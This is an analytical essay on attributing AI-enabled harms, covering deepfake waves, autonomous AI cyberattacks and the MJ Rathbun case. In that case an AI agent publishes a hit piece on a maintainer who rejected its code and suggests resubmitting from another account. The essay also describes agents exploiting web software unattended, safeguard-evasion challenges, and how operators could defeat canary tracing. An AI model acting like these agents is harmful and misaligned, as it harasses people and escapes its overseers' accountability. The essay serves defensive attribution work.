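In January 2024, analysts did trace a set of sexualized images to a community. Explicit AI-made pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X, where one stayed up for 17 hours and drew more than 45 million views, according to BNN Bloomberg. Graphika, a firm that studies social networks, traced the pictures to a thread on the anonymous message board 4chan.

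The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024) describes Graphika's evidence. The first explicit AI image of Swift in the thread appeared on January 6, 11 days before the images reportedly reached the messaging app Telegram and 12 days before they reached X. The thread also contained a challenge to get past the safeguards of commercial image generators, and users complimented one another's results. From the dates and the conversation, Graphika could work out which way the images had spread and why people in the thread had made them, which it could not have learned from reposts on X.

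Graphika said only that the images "probably" began in the challenge, and an earlier copy could have existed somewhere the firm did not look. The images may also have passed through other places, since the Daily Mail reported that a celebrity-image site had posted them on January 15. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* cites a separate finding by the news site 404 Media that the images reached X from a Telegram group dedicated to abusive images of women. That is compatible with Graphika's account, because the images could have reached the Telegram group after they appeared in the challenge.

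In the Swift case, analysts knew less about the tool than about the community the images came from. 404 Media reported that the Telegram group used tools including a free Microsoft product. OpenAI said the images had not come from its tools, and Microsoft said it was still investigating. The Grok wave was nearly the reverse, since the tool was certain from the start but nobody could identify a community of origin.

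Even a correct tracing to 4chan identifies a place where people met, not an organization. A recurring challenge has rules and rewards, but anyone can join anonymously, and the next round can start without the people who began the last one. Swift was not the community's most frequent target.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied one such community using 41 days of posts from a 4chan board where users request sexual images and others make them. About 91% of posts were anonymous. Among the named users, 61 had each shared at least five sexual AI images or videos, and together they shared 21% of the 24,105 that the researchers found. Some set rules for requests, and 17 of them taught others. These 61 users are a core of repeat offenders, much like those in the Com, and police could reasonably start with them. However, the most prolific supplied only 780 items, about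 3% of the total, and most of the rest came from people with no stable name. Some anonymous posts may have come from the same 61 people, so their real share could be larger.

The large deepfake pornography site MrDeepfakes shut down in May 2025, within a week of the US House passing a law against such images, and there is no sign that the shutdown reduced the total activity. If one organization had run this activity, closing its main site should have reduced it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) estimated how much deepfake activity to expect on three other sites after the shutdown, based on trends in other kinds of pornography on the same site. Actual activity stayed at or above the estimate on all three. On one site the rise began before the shutdown, so people moving from MrDeepfakes can't explain all of it.

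Graphika's *Abusing Athletes* (López G., 2026) uses threat analysts' phrase "tactics, techniques, and procedures" in examining sexualized images of female Olympians, but calls the people responsible simply "4chan users".

### Users, the company, or both

X initially put the responsibility on users. Its safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). There is a good case for this, because every sexualized picture of a stranger began with someone voluntarily choosing the photo and typing the request. Determined users also had alternatives to Grok. Cui and colleagues found that most of the videos on the 4chan board came from freely downloadable models, which no company can supervise once people have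 copies.

But most people on X were not running such models at home. Grok required no skill or payment, and it typically replied in under three minutes in *Asking Grok*'s sample of general use. It also published the picture under the victim's own post, which an ordinary image editor doesn't do. Vergnolle adds that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law had assessed Grok, and cites internal documents suggesting that its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A company that builds a tool into a network used by millions is better able to foresee misuse than any single user.

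*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), an analysis of German law on AI-made child abuse images, distinguishes the user from the person legally responsible for the model. It also distinguishes a developer who only releases a model from one who runs a service and can therefore store requests, enable sharing and make money from the results. X and xAI were clearly running such a service.

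A user can be responsible for a picture of a particular woman even though the company is responsible for offering the service, promoting it and leaving it open for days after the abuse was obvious. The law may still treat identical pictures differently. Ofcom can investigate Grok's images on X, but Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the regulator can't investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the British law it enforces doesn't cover that.

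### One incident or three million

Suppose 40 users ask Grok for 60 sexualized pictures of the same woman. That could be 60 incidents if each picture counts, 40 if each user counts, or one if each victim counts. The whole wave could be anything from one incident to 3 million, and the number of victims is somewhere in between. None of the four estimates included a count of victims.

Counting images is useful to a team that has to remove them, and to a prosecutor if each picture is a separate offence. But the total depends heavily on whether swimwear counts, and one user can add ten images by asking for ten versions. Counting victims measures the harm better. The image count is the same whether one woman has 60 pictures of herself online or 60 women have one each, though the harm is different. Victims are also the hardest to count, because Bouchaud found that only 6% of images showed public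 figures, so somebody would have to match the faces of private people.

Counting the wave as one incident suits anyone asking what went wrong with the product, since one feature from one company made all the images possible. But the wave then counts the same in a yearly total as a single fake picture. Its boundaries are also uncertain. Conger and colleagues' count covered nine days and the Center's covered 11, but if the incident is Grok's ability to make such images, it did not end in January. The OECD monitor has at least two entries that cover the wave, and OECD's *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026) also includes a news report about a wider rise in AI-made child abuse videos.

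A target's fame can also affect what gets recorded as an incident. The AI Incident Database files the Swift images as one incident about Swift, although the same 4chan challenge produced pictures of many other women. Few of the women who aren't public figures will ever have an incident of their own. Cui and colleagues found that private individuals made up 56% of the targets on the board they studied, and that pictures of them rarely left the thread where they first appeared.

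When a crowd is responsible, the best choice is probably one record for the whole wave of images, with researchers' estimates of the number of images and victims and an explanation of how they made them. Investigators can add linked records where there is separate evidence about a particular victim or group of users, as there may be for the woman in India. In the main record, "many X users, no known coordination" describes the people responsible better than an invented name would.

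## exploit_agent, when only the tool can be identified

The Grok images came from a known tool used by an unknown number of people. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported another case in which the tool was known, but not who was running it. The tool, exploit_agent, was a system of AI agents that found flaws in popular web software and attacked them without waiting for a person. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that Google's analysts believed this was the first cyberattack run from end to end by AI. The analysts did not name a group or a state.

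### What Google found

*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google found an exposed staging server, a machine where an intruder keeps tools and stolen files. The server held exploit_agent, which was connected to several commercial and locally hosted models. When the makers of widely used web software announced a fix, the agents compared the old code with the new, worked out which flaw the fix closed, drafted an attack and launched it. The server also held stolen data and scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells, which let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script removed webshells that other attackers had planted.

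Google's claim to a "first" is narrower than some of the coverage suggests. In the sentence that both articles quote, Google says attackers automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" without a human in the loop, but it doesn't specify who ran the password-guessing scripts or who chose the victims. Otto describes an attack with no human at any stage, whereas Lazzaroni's *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA* (2026) describes limited human intervention. The attack still marked a change. Two months earlier, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, Google had said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack outside the laboratory.

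Google published little about the operator. Otto writes that the attribution rests on Russian-language comments in the code, including an instruction in a configuration file to enter the keys for AI models there instead of in a chat. According to another part of the file, which Markovic quotes, the keys are for an "exploit_agent pilot". So the system's name was already on the server, and the operator may have regarded the attacks as a trial.

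The Russian comments suggest a Russian-speaking author, though a model may have written the one that says to put keys in a file and not in a chat, because coding assistants give their users the same advice. Models usually answer in the language they are addressed in, so a Russian-speaking user would still be the best guess, but a comment written by a model is weaker evidence than one a person typed. The operator could also have bought or copied the code from a Russian speaker.

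The victim data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Lazzaroni notes that Google named none of them and did not confirm that all had been compromised. An interest in French sites could reflect a political motive, a buyer who wanted French data, or just a list of addresses that someone already had. The script for removing other attackers' webshells suggests competition over access, which is common among criminals, but a spy might also want sole access to a server. In terms of the Diamond Model, Google could describe the capability in detail, part of the infrastructure and some of the victims, but only a probable language for the adversary.

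### From a language to a nationality

The headlines went further than this. Otto's headline refers to "Russian-speaking hackers", which is fair apart from the plural, since the published evidence doesn't show that more than one person was involved. One version of the headline on The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* describes the hackers as "targeting France", although Google had described an interest in certain French websites. In Portugal, Gonçalves (2026), in *Primeiro "sem intervenção humana"*, called it an attack "de russos" (by Russians). Stevenson (2026), in *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack*, called the software itself Russian, above a picture that included Vladimir Putin.

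The language doesn't establish a nationality, just as the GTG-2002 operator's request for replies in Russian didn't. The picture of Putin hints at a state sponsor, but Google offered no evidence of one. Analysts had already read too much into Russian-language posts when they took Anonymous Sudan for a Russian front.

Language can be much better evidence than it was here. VMRay's *Execution-Level Analysis of a Russian-Speaking Multi-Operator Intrusion Campaign* describes a control console with comment threads, a shared knowledge base and a chat for agents. The console labeled each entry as the work of a human or an agent. Its interface was mostly in Russian and included an instruction for operators to write in Russian. That instruction makes little sense unless there are colleagues who can read it, so VMRay had good grounds for describing more than one Russian-speaking operator. This evidence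 does not show their citizenship or whether a government employed them.

### Why unrelated operators look alike

If exploit_agent was a private pilot project, its traces in a second intrusion would be a useful lead until somebody copied the software from the exposed server. But many attackers use agents that anyone can get. Markovic lists five frameworks that Google's analysts have seen in intrusions: ARTEX, CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike AI. Google described these as open-source tools for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The groups experimenting with such tools include criminals after money and suspected Chinese espionage groups. Otto adds that Google saw frameworks including CAIRN and PentAGI in activity against an American aerospace organization and organizations across Asia. Those sightings could involve one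 operator or several, and the framework names aren't enough to tell which.

Agents make this problem worse than ordinary shared tools do. Two people who download the same remote-control program still decide what to do with it, and an analyst can compare their decisions. An agent makes many of those decisions itself. The harness may determine the order of steps, file names and the form of requests, while the model tends to choose similar next steps when given similar instructions and results. Analysts have treated such details as a person's habits, which is why Unit 42's rules for promoting a cluster rely on exact commands and configurations. Two strangers using the same agent can produce closely matching commands without having shared a teacher or a chat room.

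ARTEX shows how quickly such traces can spread. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026, and "a variety of malicious cyber actors" had begun using it by August. They stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, they compromised customers of a backup service, which gave them access to the systems of more than 2,250 other organizations. The developer withdrew the software in October, but altered copies, archived copies and a commercial version remained available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet.

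The person who built ARTEX is easier to identify than most of the people who attack with it. In *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, Greig (2026) reports that the developer is a Chinese cybersecurity engineer who denied responsibility for crimes committed with the software. Even if a toolmaker should answer for such crimes, the developer's nationality is not evidence of who attacked a Korean bank. Greig writes that both criminals and nation-states use ARTEX.

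The model is also a poor clue to the attacker's nationality. ARTEX has no model of its own and works with several, including Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi. The FBI says Chinese models are the most common on the attacker-controlled copies that researchers examined. It says models from the DeepSeek Flash family dominate because they are capable, fairly cheap and don't visibly resist requests framed as penetration testing. Attackers outside China, in Brazil for example, would have the same reasons to choose them.

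In November, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, Unit 42, 2026) described campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools but left "distinct operational traces". Defenders can learn to recognize an agent from these traces even when it uses ordinary software. The traces help with attribution only if they differ from one operator to the next.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) lists signs of an attack by an AI agent, but most of them don't show which agent was used. They include very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered credentials, all of which the FBI describes as common characteristics of agents. Because attacks by different agents look so similar, the notice adds details that distinguish ARTEX from the rest, such as the word "artex" in file names or in the text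 a program sends to identify itself to a website. These details can narrow the search to one harness, unless the operator has changed the text, but they can't distinguish one ARTEX user from another.

### How much a match is worth

A short calculation shows how much a shared tool weakens a match. Suppose analysts track a group called A and think, before looking at the trait, that there is a 5% chance that A carried out a new attack. A shows the trait in 80% of its attacks. If q is the share of everyone else's attacks that show it, then after a match

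chance that A did it = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × q).

With invented numbers, the result for 1,000 attacks is as follows.

| | Trait rare elsewhere (q = 2%) | Trait common elsewhere (q = 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by A that show the trait, out of 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Attacks by others that show it, out of 950 | 19 | 380 |
| Chance that A carried out a matching attack | 40 of 59, or about 68% | 40 of 420, or about 9.5% |

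A behaves identically in both columns. The first may be realistic if A wrote its own harness, but the second is closer if A downloaded a popular one. The same match makes A the leading suspect in the first column but barely raises suspicion of A in the second.

Analysts rarely know q. The 1,600 exposed consoles show that ARTEX is not rare, but the count doesn't measure its share of attacks. A company may be running a console to test its own network, one attacker may run several, and many more consoles are probably hidden behind firewalls. The share can also change quickly, as it did with the Grok requests. Within ten weeks, ARTEX attracted an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a rough sign of interest.

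More traits don't help if they all come from the same harness. In the second column, the trait is twice as common in A's attacks as in others', so it doubles the odds that A is responsible. Suppose an analyst finds six such traits, such as a file name, a request format and an order of steps, and treats them as independent. Doubling the odds six times multiplies them by 64 and raises the chance that A is responsible from 5% to about 77%. But if one download produces all six, finding the first makes the other five nearly certain, whoever the attacker is. The report will look far more convincing with six matching traits, but the correct figure is about 9.5%, the same as with one.

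One independent trace can raise the chance that A was responsible much more than the harness match does. Suppose the proceeds went to a payment address that appears in 30% of A's attacks and 0.1% of others', making it 300 times as common in A's. Added to the harness match, the address raises the chance from 9.5% to about 97%. Without the harness match, the chance would still be about 94%, so nearly all of the increase comes from the address.

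### Traces of a tool and traces of a person

An analyst therefore has to ask what produced each trace before counting it. A few recur in reports on agent attacks.

| Trace | What it mainly identifies | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast decisions and retries | An agent of some kind | Most agents work this way |
| "artex" in a request or file name | The harness | Many people use it, and anyone can change the text |
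| The model the agent ran on | The model | Operators can switch or mix models |
| A file of standing instructions | Whoever wrote it | Others can copy it |
| A key for an AI model | An account with the provider | The key may be stolen |
| A chat account that gives the agent orders | The operator | Several people may share it |
| A payment address | Whoever collects the money | That may be a business partner |

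The lower rows are generally more useful for finding a person, but how widely a trace is shared also matters. A private harness can narrow the search to very few people, while a widely shared instruction file may not narrow it at all. An altered copy of ARTEX is somewhere in between. The changes may be as useful as a custom loader if one operator made them and kept them private, but if the operator published them, they are another trait that many users share.

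Anthropic based its attribution of GTG-1002 partly on the fact that its operators kept office hours and took weekends off. Such evidence is weaker when an agent can work all night. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) describes an agent that was mapping a ministry's network by itself. The timing of that traffic shows when the program was running, but the person behind it might have been asleep. An analyst can still learn about the person's schedule from the times when somebody gave the agent new orders, but those messages are usually in the logs of the operator or the model's provider, which the victim never sees.

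### One operator with several sets of habits

Investigators who can identify only the tool may mistake unrelated people who share it for one group, or mistake one operator who switches models for several. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes a setup with several routes to AI models, which ran through different agent programs. One route led to a model labeled DeepSeek through a relay that imitated Anthropic's service, another went directly to DeepSeek, and a third used Alibaba's Qwen. If these combinations of model and program behave differently, victims attacked on the same day could see what looked like different intruders.

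Unit 42 found a similar mixture in an earlier campaign. According to IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, the attacker ran an agent called Hermes and used DeepSeek, with Claude Code for testing connections. There were also signs of two more agent programs, Codex and Qwen Code. The attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets using both autonomous and manual methods, but Unit 42 could confirm only three successes. Hermes also appears in the Thai case, but that alone is no reason to connect the two, since unrelated attackers can use the same agent.

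A missing trait can also mislead the analyst. If A has shown a trait in 80% of its past attacks and only 2% of others show it, its absence from a new attack cuts the chance that A was responsible from 5% to about 1%. This holds only if A keeps its old habits. If A changed models last week, the 80% is out of date and the analyst may have nearly ruled out the right suspect. Changing a model may only take a new line in a settings file, whereas a human crew would have needed time to retrain.

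The operator's instructions may survive such a change. The Chinese-speaking operator's central file set out five stages for each target, from preparation to a final report. Someone who has written such a file will probably want to keep it when a cheaper model comes out. An agent's instructions may therefore give analysts more stable evidence than its behavior does, although victims seldom see the instructions.

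Counting agents is also a poor way to count people. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where about 17,000 people ran 1.5 million accounts, an average of nearly 90 each. Moltbook was not an attack, but an analyst who gave each agent in an intrusion its own activity cluster could easily overcount the people involved by a similar factor.

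### From skill to resources

Analysts have also used the skill an attack required to estimate who could have carried it out. Elaborate malware used to require several programmers, months of work and someone to pay them, so it suggested a government or an established criminal group, an inference that depends on labor being expensive.

The security company Check Point ran into this problem with the VoidLink malware in 2026. It first attributed VoidLink to a team, then reassessed it as largely the work of one developer using AI. The first attribution was reasonable by the old standard, which treated high-quality code as a sign of a team. The quality of VoidLink's code had become poor evidence of how many people built it, although it was still good evidence of what the malware could do.

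Attacks in progress raise the same difficulty. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a criminal who used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instructions for agents to plan, build and run a campaign to steal login credentials in under six hours. The campaign compromised thousands of credentials, a scale and speed that ITPro says is usually associated with larger groups. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. Townsend (2026) reports a similar warning from Google in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. If attackers can achieve that reach without a state's resources, it is no longer good evidence that a state was responsible.

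A clumsy attack with a free framework also doesn't rule out a government, since suspected Chinese espionage groups are experimenting with these frameworks. Google says the tools currently "trade stealth for velocity", so even a capable group that uses them may leave obvious traces, which an analyst could mistake for inexperience.

Some skills may still be informative, such as knowing which files matter inside a ministry or staying hidden for a year, because a framework doesn't obviously supply them. But that judgement will date quickly, because each new model may be able to do more of the work. It seems safer to record what an attacker achieved separately from any estimate of the attacker's budget, and to give that estimate low confidence unless there is evidence of salaries, staff or purchases.

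A rare tool is still useful for linking incidents. If VoidLink's code turns up in two intrusions and nobody has sold or leaked it, the intrusions are probably connected, regardless of how many people wrote the code or how long it took.

### What still distinguishes operators

A good reply to this is that an attack involves more than tradecraft. Somebody also has to obtain servers, decide what is worth stealing and collect the proceeds, and people make mistakes while doing so.

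The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) shows how an attacker's choices can stand out from automated work. The attacker used Claude Code and OpenClaw, another agent program, to support an operation that scanned millions of targets and broke into more than 900. The scanning was indiscriminate, and any other user of the same setup could have produced much the same pattern. After the break-ins, the attacker sorted the victims and checked the stolen data before deciding where to concentrate. Those choices are better evidence of what the attacker wanted than the scanning is.

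Money also leaves traces. CloudSEK's *AI Agent-Driven Offensive Operation* describes an operator who gave orders to a fleet of agents over Telegram. The agents ran the intrusions unattended and sent back stolen credentials, cryptocurrency wallet keys and income from mining cryptocurrency on victims' machines. Even if the operator had replaced every model in the fleet, they would still have needed somewhere to receive the money. Financial traces are less helpful in espionage cases, where often no money comes from the victim.

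Agents may leave more evidence of their operators than older tools did. CloudSEK's investigators worked from saved transcripts of the agents' sessions, exported databases and the operator's command history. A person who breaks into a network by hand doesn't normally write down each step and the reason for it, but someone directing an agent has to put at least some of this into words, and the harness may save it.

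The reply has limits because agents are taking over some of these choices too. In Unit 42's Hermes case, ShieldCortex, a security vendor, reports that the agent had difficulty with one target and then chose for itself which other software flaws to look for. Target selection is evidence about a person only if a person selected the targets. The same agent also exposed the attacker's whole set of tools by starting a file server in its home directory. Human hackers have given themselves away through similar slips for decades, but the agent made this one. The exposed tools were valuable to investigators, but the slip is only weak evidence that the operator was careless, and another Hermes user's agent might make it too.

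The FBI's December notice lists internet addresses of servers used in attacks but warns that cloud companies may since have reassigned those addresses to harmless customers. An address is therefore useful mainly for the period when investigators saw the attacker using it.

The public cases are also a biased sample. exploit_agent, the Bissa scanner, the Thai operation, the Hermes campaign and the CloudSEK case all came to light because a person or an agent left servers or directories open to the internet, where investigators could read the operators' files. Operators who close their directories will be underrepresented in such reports, and their victims may have only the traces of a common model and harness to work from. The reply is strong for careless operators, but nobody knows what share of all operators they are.

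For exploit_agent, the keys on the server may be the best remaining lead. If the operator paid for access, the companies that issued the keys might have records that lead to a name. If the keys were stolen, as in the Storm-2139 case, they would lead to another victim.

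## MJ Rathbun, a named agent with an unknown owner

In February 2026, an author called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh after he turned down a piece of code. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. He had little information about the author beyond that name, whereas analysts in the exploit_agent case could identify the software but had no name for whoever ran it.

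### What came out, and when

The code offered a small speed improvement and came from a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) noted that the account's profile had a row of crab and lobster emoji, which hinted at the use of OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into an agent on the user's own computer. Shambaugh closed the request. He explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand any new code.

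Within about 40 minutes, according to Longterm Wiki, the account had published "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" and linked to it under the rejected code. A second post, *Two Hours of War* (2026), signed MJ Rathbun, says its author looked up Shambaugh's profile and past contributions, found that the project had accepted a 25% speedup from him but not the author's 36% speedup, and wrote a "scathing blog post". The post includes some of the commands. It mentions no instruction from a person, but the author could easily have left one out.

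On February 12, when Shambaugh first wrote about the attack, the public knew the agent's account, its blog and the software it probably ran on. By then the account had posted an apology, and it continued to submit code to other projects. In a second post, Shambaugh reported that nobody had claimed the agent and that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with it. He also found that the news site Ars Technica, in its coverage of the story, had attributed quotations to him that an AI tool had made up. The site retracted the article.

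Shambaugh then asked for help with forensics. In a third post on The Shamblog, he showed that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours in. He also plotted its activity by time of day, much as Anthropic had used office hours as a clue to GTG-1002. But much of the activity was replies, so he thought the plot mostly showed when American users were awake.

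He invited the owner to come forward, anonymously if they liked. Anyone claiming to be the owner had to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of Rathbun's accounts, which would prove they controlled the account without revealing their name.

About six days after the attack, an anonymous person published a statement on the agent's blog. Shambaugh's fourth post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, quotes it at length. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could fix bugs in scientific software. They said they had told it to find projects, submit fixes, answer comments and blog about its work, and had given it its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine. When it reported a comment, they usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. After the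 agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional".

The operator did not explain why they then left the agent running for six days. They had also switched among models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did.

### What nobody verified

The statement's appearance on the blog showed that the operator could post there, but not that the statement was true. Outsiders never saw the private messages between the operator and the agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* reports that neither the operator nor the underlying model was identified, and it lists "MJ Rathbun" as both a deployer and an AI system. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and demographic but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt.

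Much of the evidence may no longer exist. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported that the operator was deleting the virtual machine and the server. Shambaugh had asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record, but the account contains only the agent's public activity.

*No One to Blame* (2026), a study of how AI systems can leave nobody accountable, used the incident as one of three public sources on OpenClaw. It used "not detected" instead of "absent" when it found no sign of a problem, because a problem might leave no trace in public material. Similarly, an order to attack Shambaugh may have existed even though none has been found.

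### Four things called MJ Rathbun

In a statement quoted in bb88's *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun*, the operator uses the name for "the OpenClaw agent I set up". But a comment from the agent's account, quoted by Shambaugh, says that "MJ" had deployed the agent and told it to stop arguing with maintainers. In that comment, the name refers to the operator, or perhaps to the account. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused, and it probably was, but readers of the news coverage were no better able to tell what the name referred to.

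| What the name can refer to | In this case | How it can come apart from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| An account | crabby-rathbun on GitHub | It can stay online after the agent stops, and anyone with the password can post from it |
| A persona file | SOUL.md, the text that sets the agent's character | Anyone can copy it into another agent, and the agent can rewrite it |
| A running agent | An OpenClaw program on a virtual machine | It can carry on with another model, file or account |
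| A person | The anonymous operator | They can start a new agent under a new name |

Several of these separations happened or nearly happened within two weeks. According to Longterm Wiki, the agent suggested resubmitting the rejected code from a different account, which would have separated the agent from its name. The operator also wrote on the agent's blog, so the site had more than one author. The operator changed models too, so the attack and the apology may have come from different companies' models, with only the account and some files in common. According to the persona file, the agent starts each session fresh and its files are its memory.

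The persona file is now public, so a stranger could give it to a new agent. That agent might well behave like the first one, but it would have a different account and a different person behind it. Somebody has already used the name for a cryptocurrency, RATHBUN, created within two hours of the story going viral. Shambaugh thinks it was probably the work of opportunists.

"MJ Rathbun did it" is therefore true in a sense but identifies none of the four. GitHub can act on the account without knowing more. A company that wants to know why its model wrote the attack needs the persona file, the model and the messages. Someone who wants damages or a meaningful apology needs to find the person. The label "Scattered Spider" covered many people who might be mistaken for one gang, whereas MJ Rathbun's single name, profile and personality made it easy to overlook that there was a person to find.

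### Who wrote the attack?

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator directing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted a chatbot by hand.

There is strong evidence that an AI wrote Rathbun's posts. The account produced research and posts of about 1,000 words back to back, faster than a person could have managed, and they contained the invented facts and stylistic tics typical of AI text. The operator's statement, by contrast, has spelling mistakes, and its curly apostrophes suggest a word processor, whereas the agent's posts use straight ones. Still, some doubt was reasonable. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and noted that Moltbook, the social network for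 agents, was full of people posing as AI. Shambaugh cites an estimate from Tsinghua University that 54% of Moltbook's activity came from such people, though it's unclear whether that includes people who only prompted an agent.

Nearly all of this evidence would look the same if the operator had typed one sentence telling the agent to hit back. An agent under orders would also work for 59 hours and write quickly. The evidence for the first explanation over the second is mostly the operator's own word, plus comments and a persona file from accounts the operator controlled. The operator is anonymous and has an obvious reason to play down their part. Shambaugh also considers the apology and the lack of further attacks inconsistent with trolling, but a troll who had caused more trouble than expected might have stopped too. His odds of nearly four to one between the first two explanations seem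 too high. Daniel Feenberg, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt.

Even if the agent acted unprompted, the source of its combativeness is unclear. The persona file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contains the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", but also "Don't be an asshole." Misspellings in some lines suggest that a person typed them. Other lines read like AI text, and OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it. The operator said they did not know when some lines had appeared. The file includes an instruction to inform the user of any change, so either the operator wrote those lines, the agent ignored the instruction, or the operator paid no attention.

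Shambaugh argues that the exact scenario makes little difference to the public, because harassment that is easy to carry out and hard to trace is a threat either way. That's right about the threat, but the scenario does affect blame, since ordering an attack on a stranger is worse than carelessly leaving an agent unsupervised. In all three cases, though, someone controlled the accounts and could have stopped the posts, so an investigator can look for that person without first determining who chose the words.

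### Tracing an agent through its model provider

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to identify an agent's owner when the agent uses a model hosted by a company. It starts from a gap between the victim's records and the model provider's. The victim sees the agent's messages but not the account billed for its model. The provider has logs tied to accounts but can't tell which session the victim is complaining about. The gap also exists when the owner means no harm, as it did when an agent run by its own developer broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

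The proposed solution is to plant a canary, a distinctive signal that travels through the agent into the provider's logs. The victim, the provider, and an authority such as the police or a platform's abuse team have to cooperate, but the operator does not need to know about it.

1. The victim reports the agent, and the authority works out what the agent reads.
2. The authority puts the canary where the agent will read it and records the time.
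3. It sends the canary and a narrow time window to every participating provider.
4. Each provider searches its sessions from that window and produces a ranked list of matches.
5. The provider warns or suspends the account holder, or gives the authority information under legal process.

The simplest canary is a string such as "RMA-7T4Q19" in a support message. If the agent passes the message to its model unchanged, the string appears in the log. In the experiments, providers could recover every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a server response, as long as it reached the model. Some codes didn't reach the model because software summarized or stripped down a web page first.

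An operator can try to avoid tracing by having another program paraphrase everything before it reaches the model. Chocron and colleagues therefore use properties that are harder to remove, such as a caller's mood, a habit of speech or a page's layout. Each is too common to identify anyone, so the authority secretly draws *k* properties from a list of *n*, and a session counts as a match if the provider detects at least *m* of those *k*. In the conversation experiment, *n* was 30. With *k* = 5 and *m* = 3, the operator has to remove at least three of the five chosen properties to escape. Since the choice is secret, the operator can be certain of escaping only by removing *n* − *m* + 1 properties from the whole list, which is 28 of 30.

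Chocron and colleagues tested this on synthetic chats, on real web pages and on an agent that attacked 15 practice websites. They planted five properties each time and required three matches for the chats and four for the web pages and the agent.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | After general paraphrasing | After rewriting aimed at the listed properties | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
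| Chats | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking agent | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Paraphrasing did little to hinder tracing outside chats, but an operator who knew the list of planted properties could defeat most of the tracing in chats when there were five. With nine, targeted rewriting of chats reduced recovery only to 84.7%. The rewriting also doubled the length of the messages and lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them, which would inconvenience a scammer.

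A third kind of evader drops every session that contains too many listed properties. This worked, but at strict settings it meant discarding 84% of ordinary chats, 46% of web pages and 43% of hacking sessions. That would be a serious loss for a business, but it may be tolerable for an attacker whose attempts cost almost nothing.

False matches add up when many sessions are searched. If 10,000 sessions were active at a provider during the window, the rates in the table imply that the search would return about 150 innocent sessions for a chat, 360 for a hacking agent and 1,060 for a web page, along with the right one if it's found. A stricter setting for chats, with nine properties and six matches required, would cut the innocent sessions to 20 but find only 79% of the marked ones. Repeating the search with fresh properties should shorten the list further, if the errors are independent. The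 rates are also uncertain. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect, and the false-match rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions. Chocron and colleagues describe the result as a list of candidates for review, and it should be used only that way.

### Would it have found Rathbun's owner?

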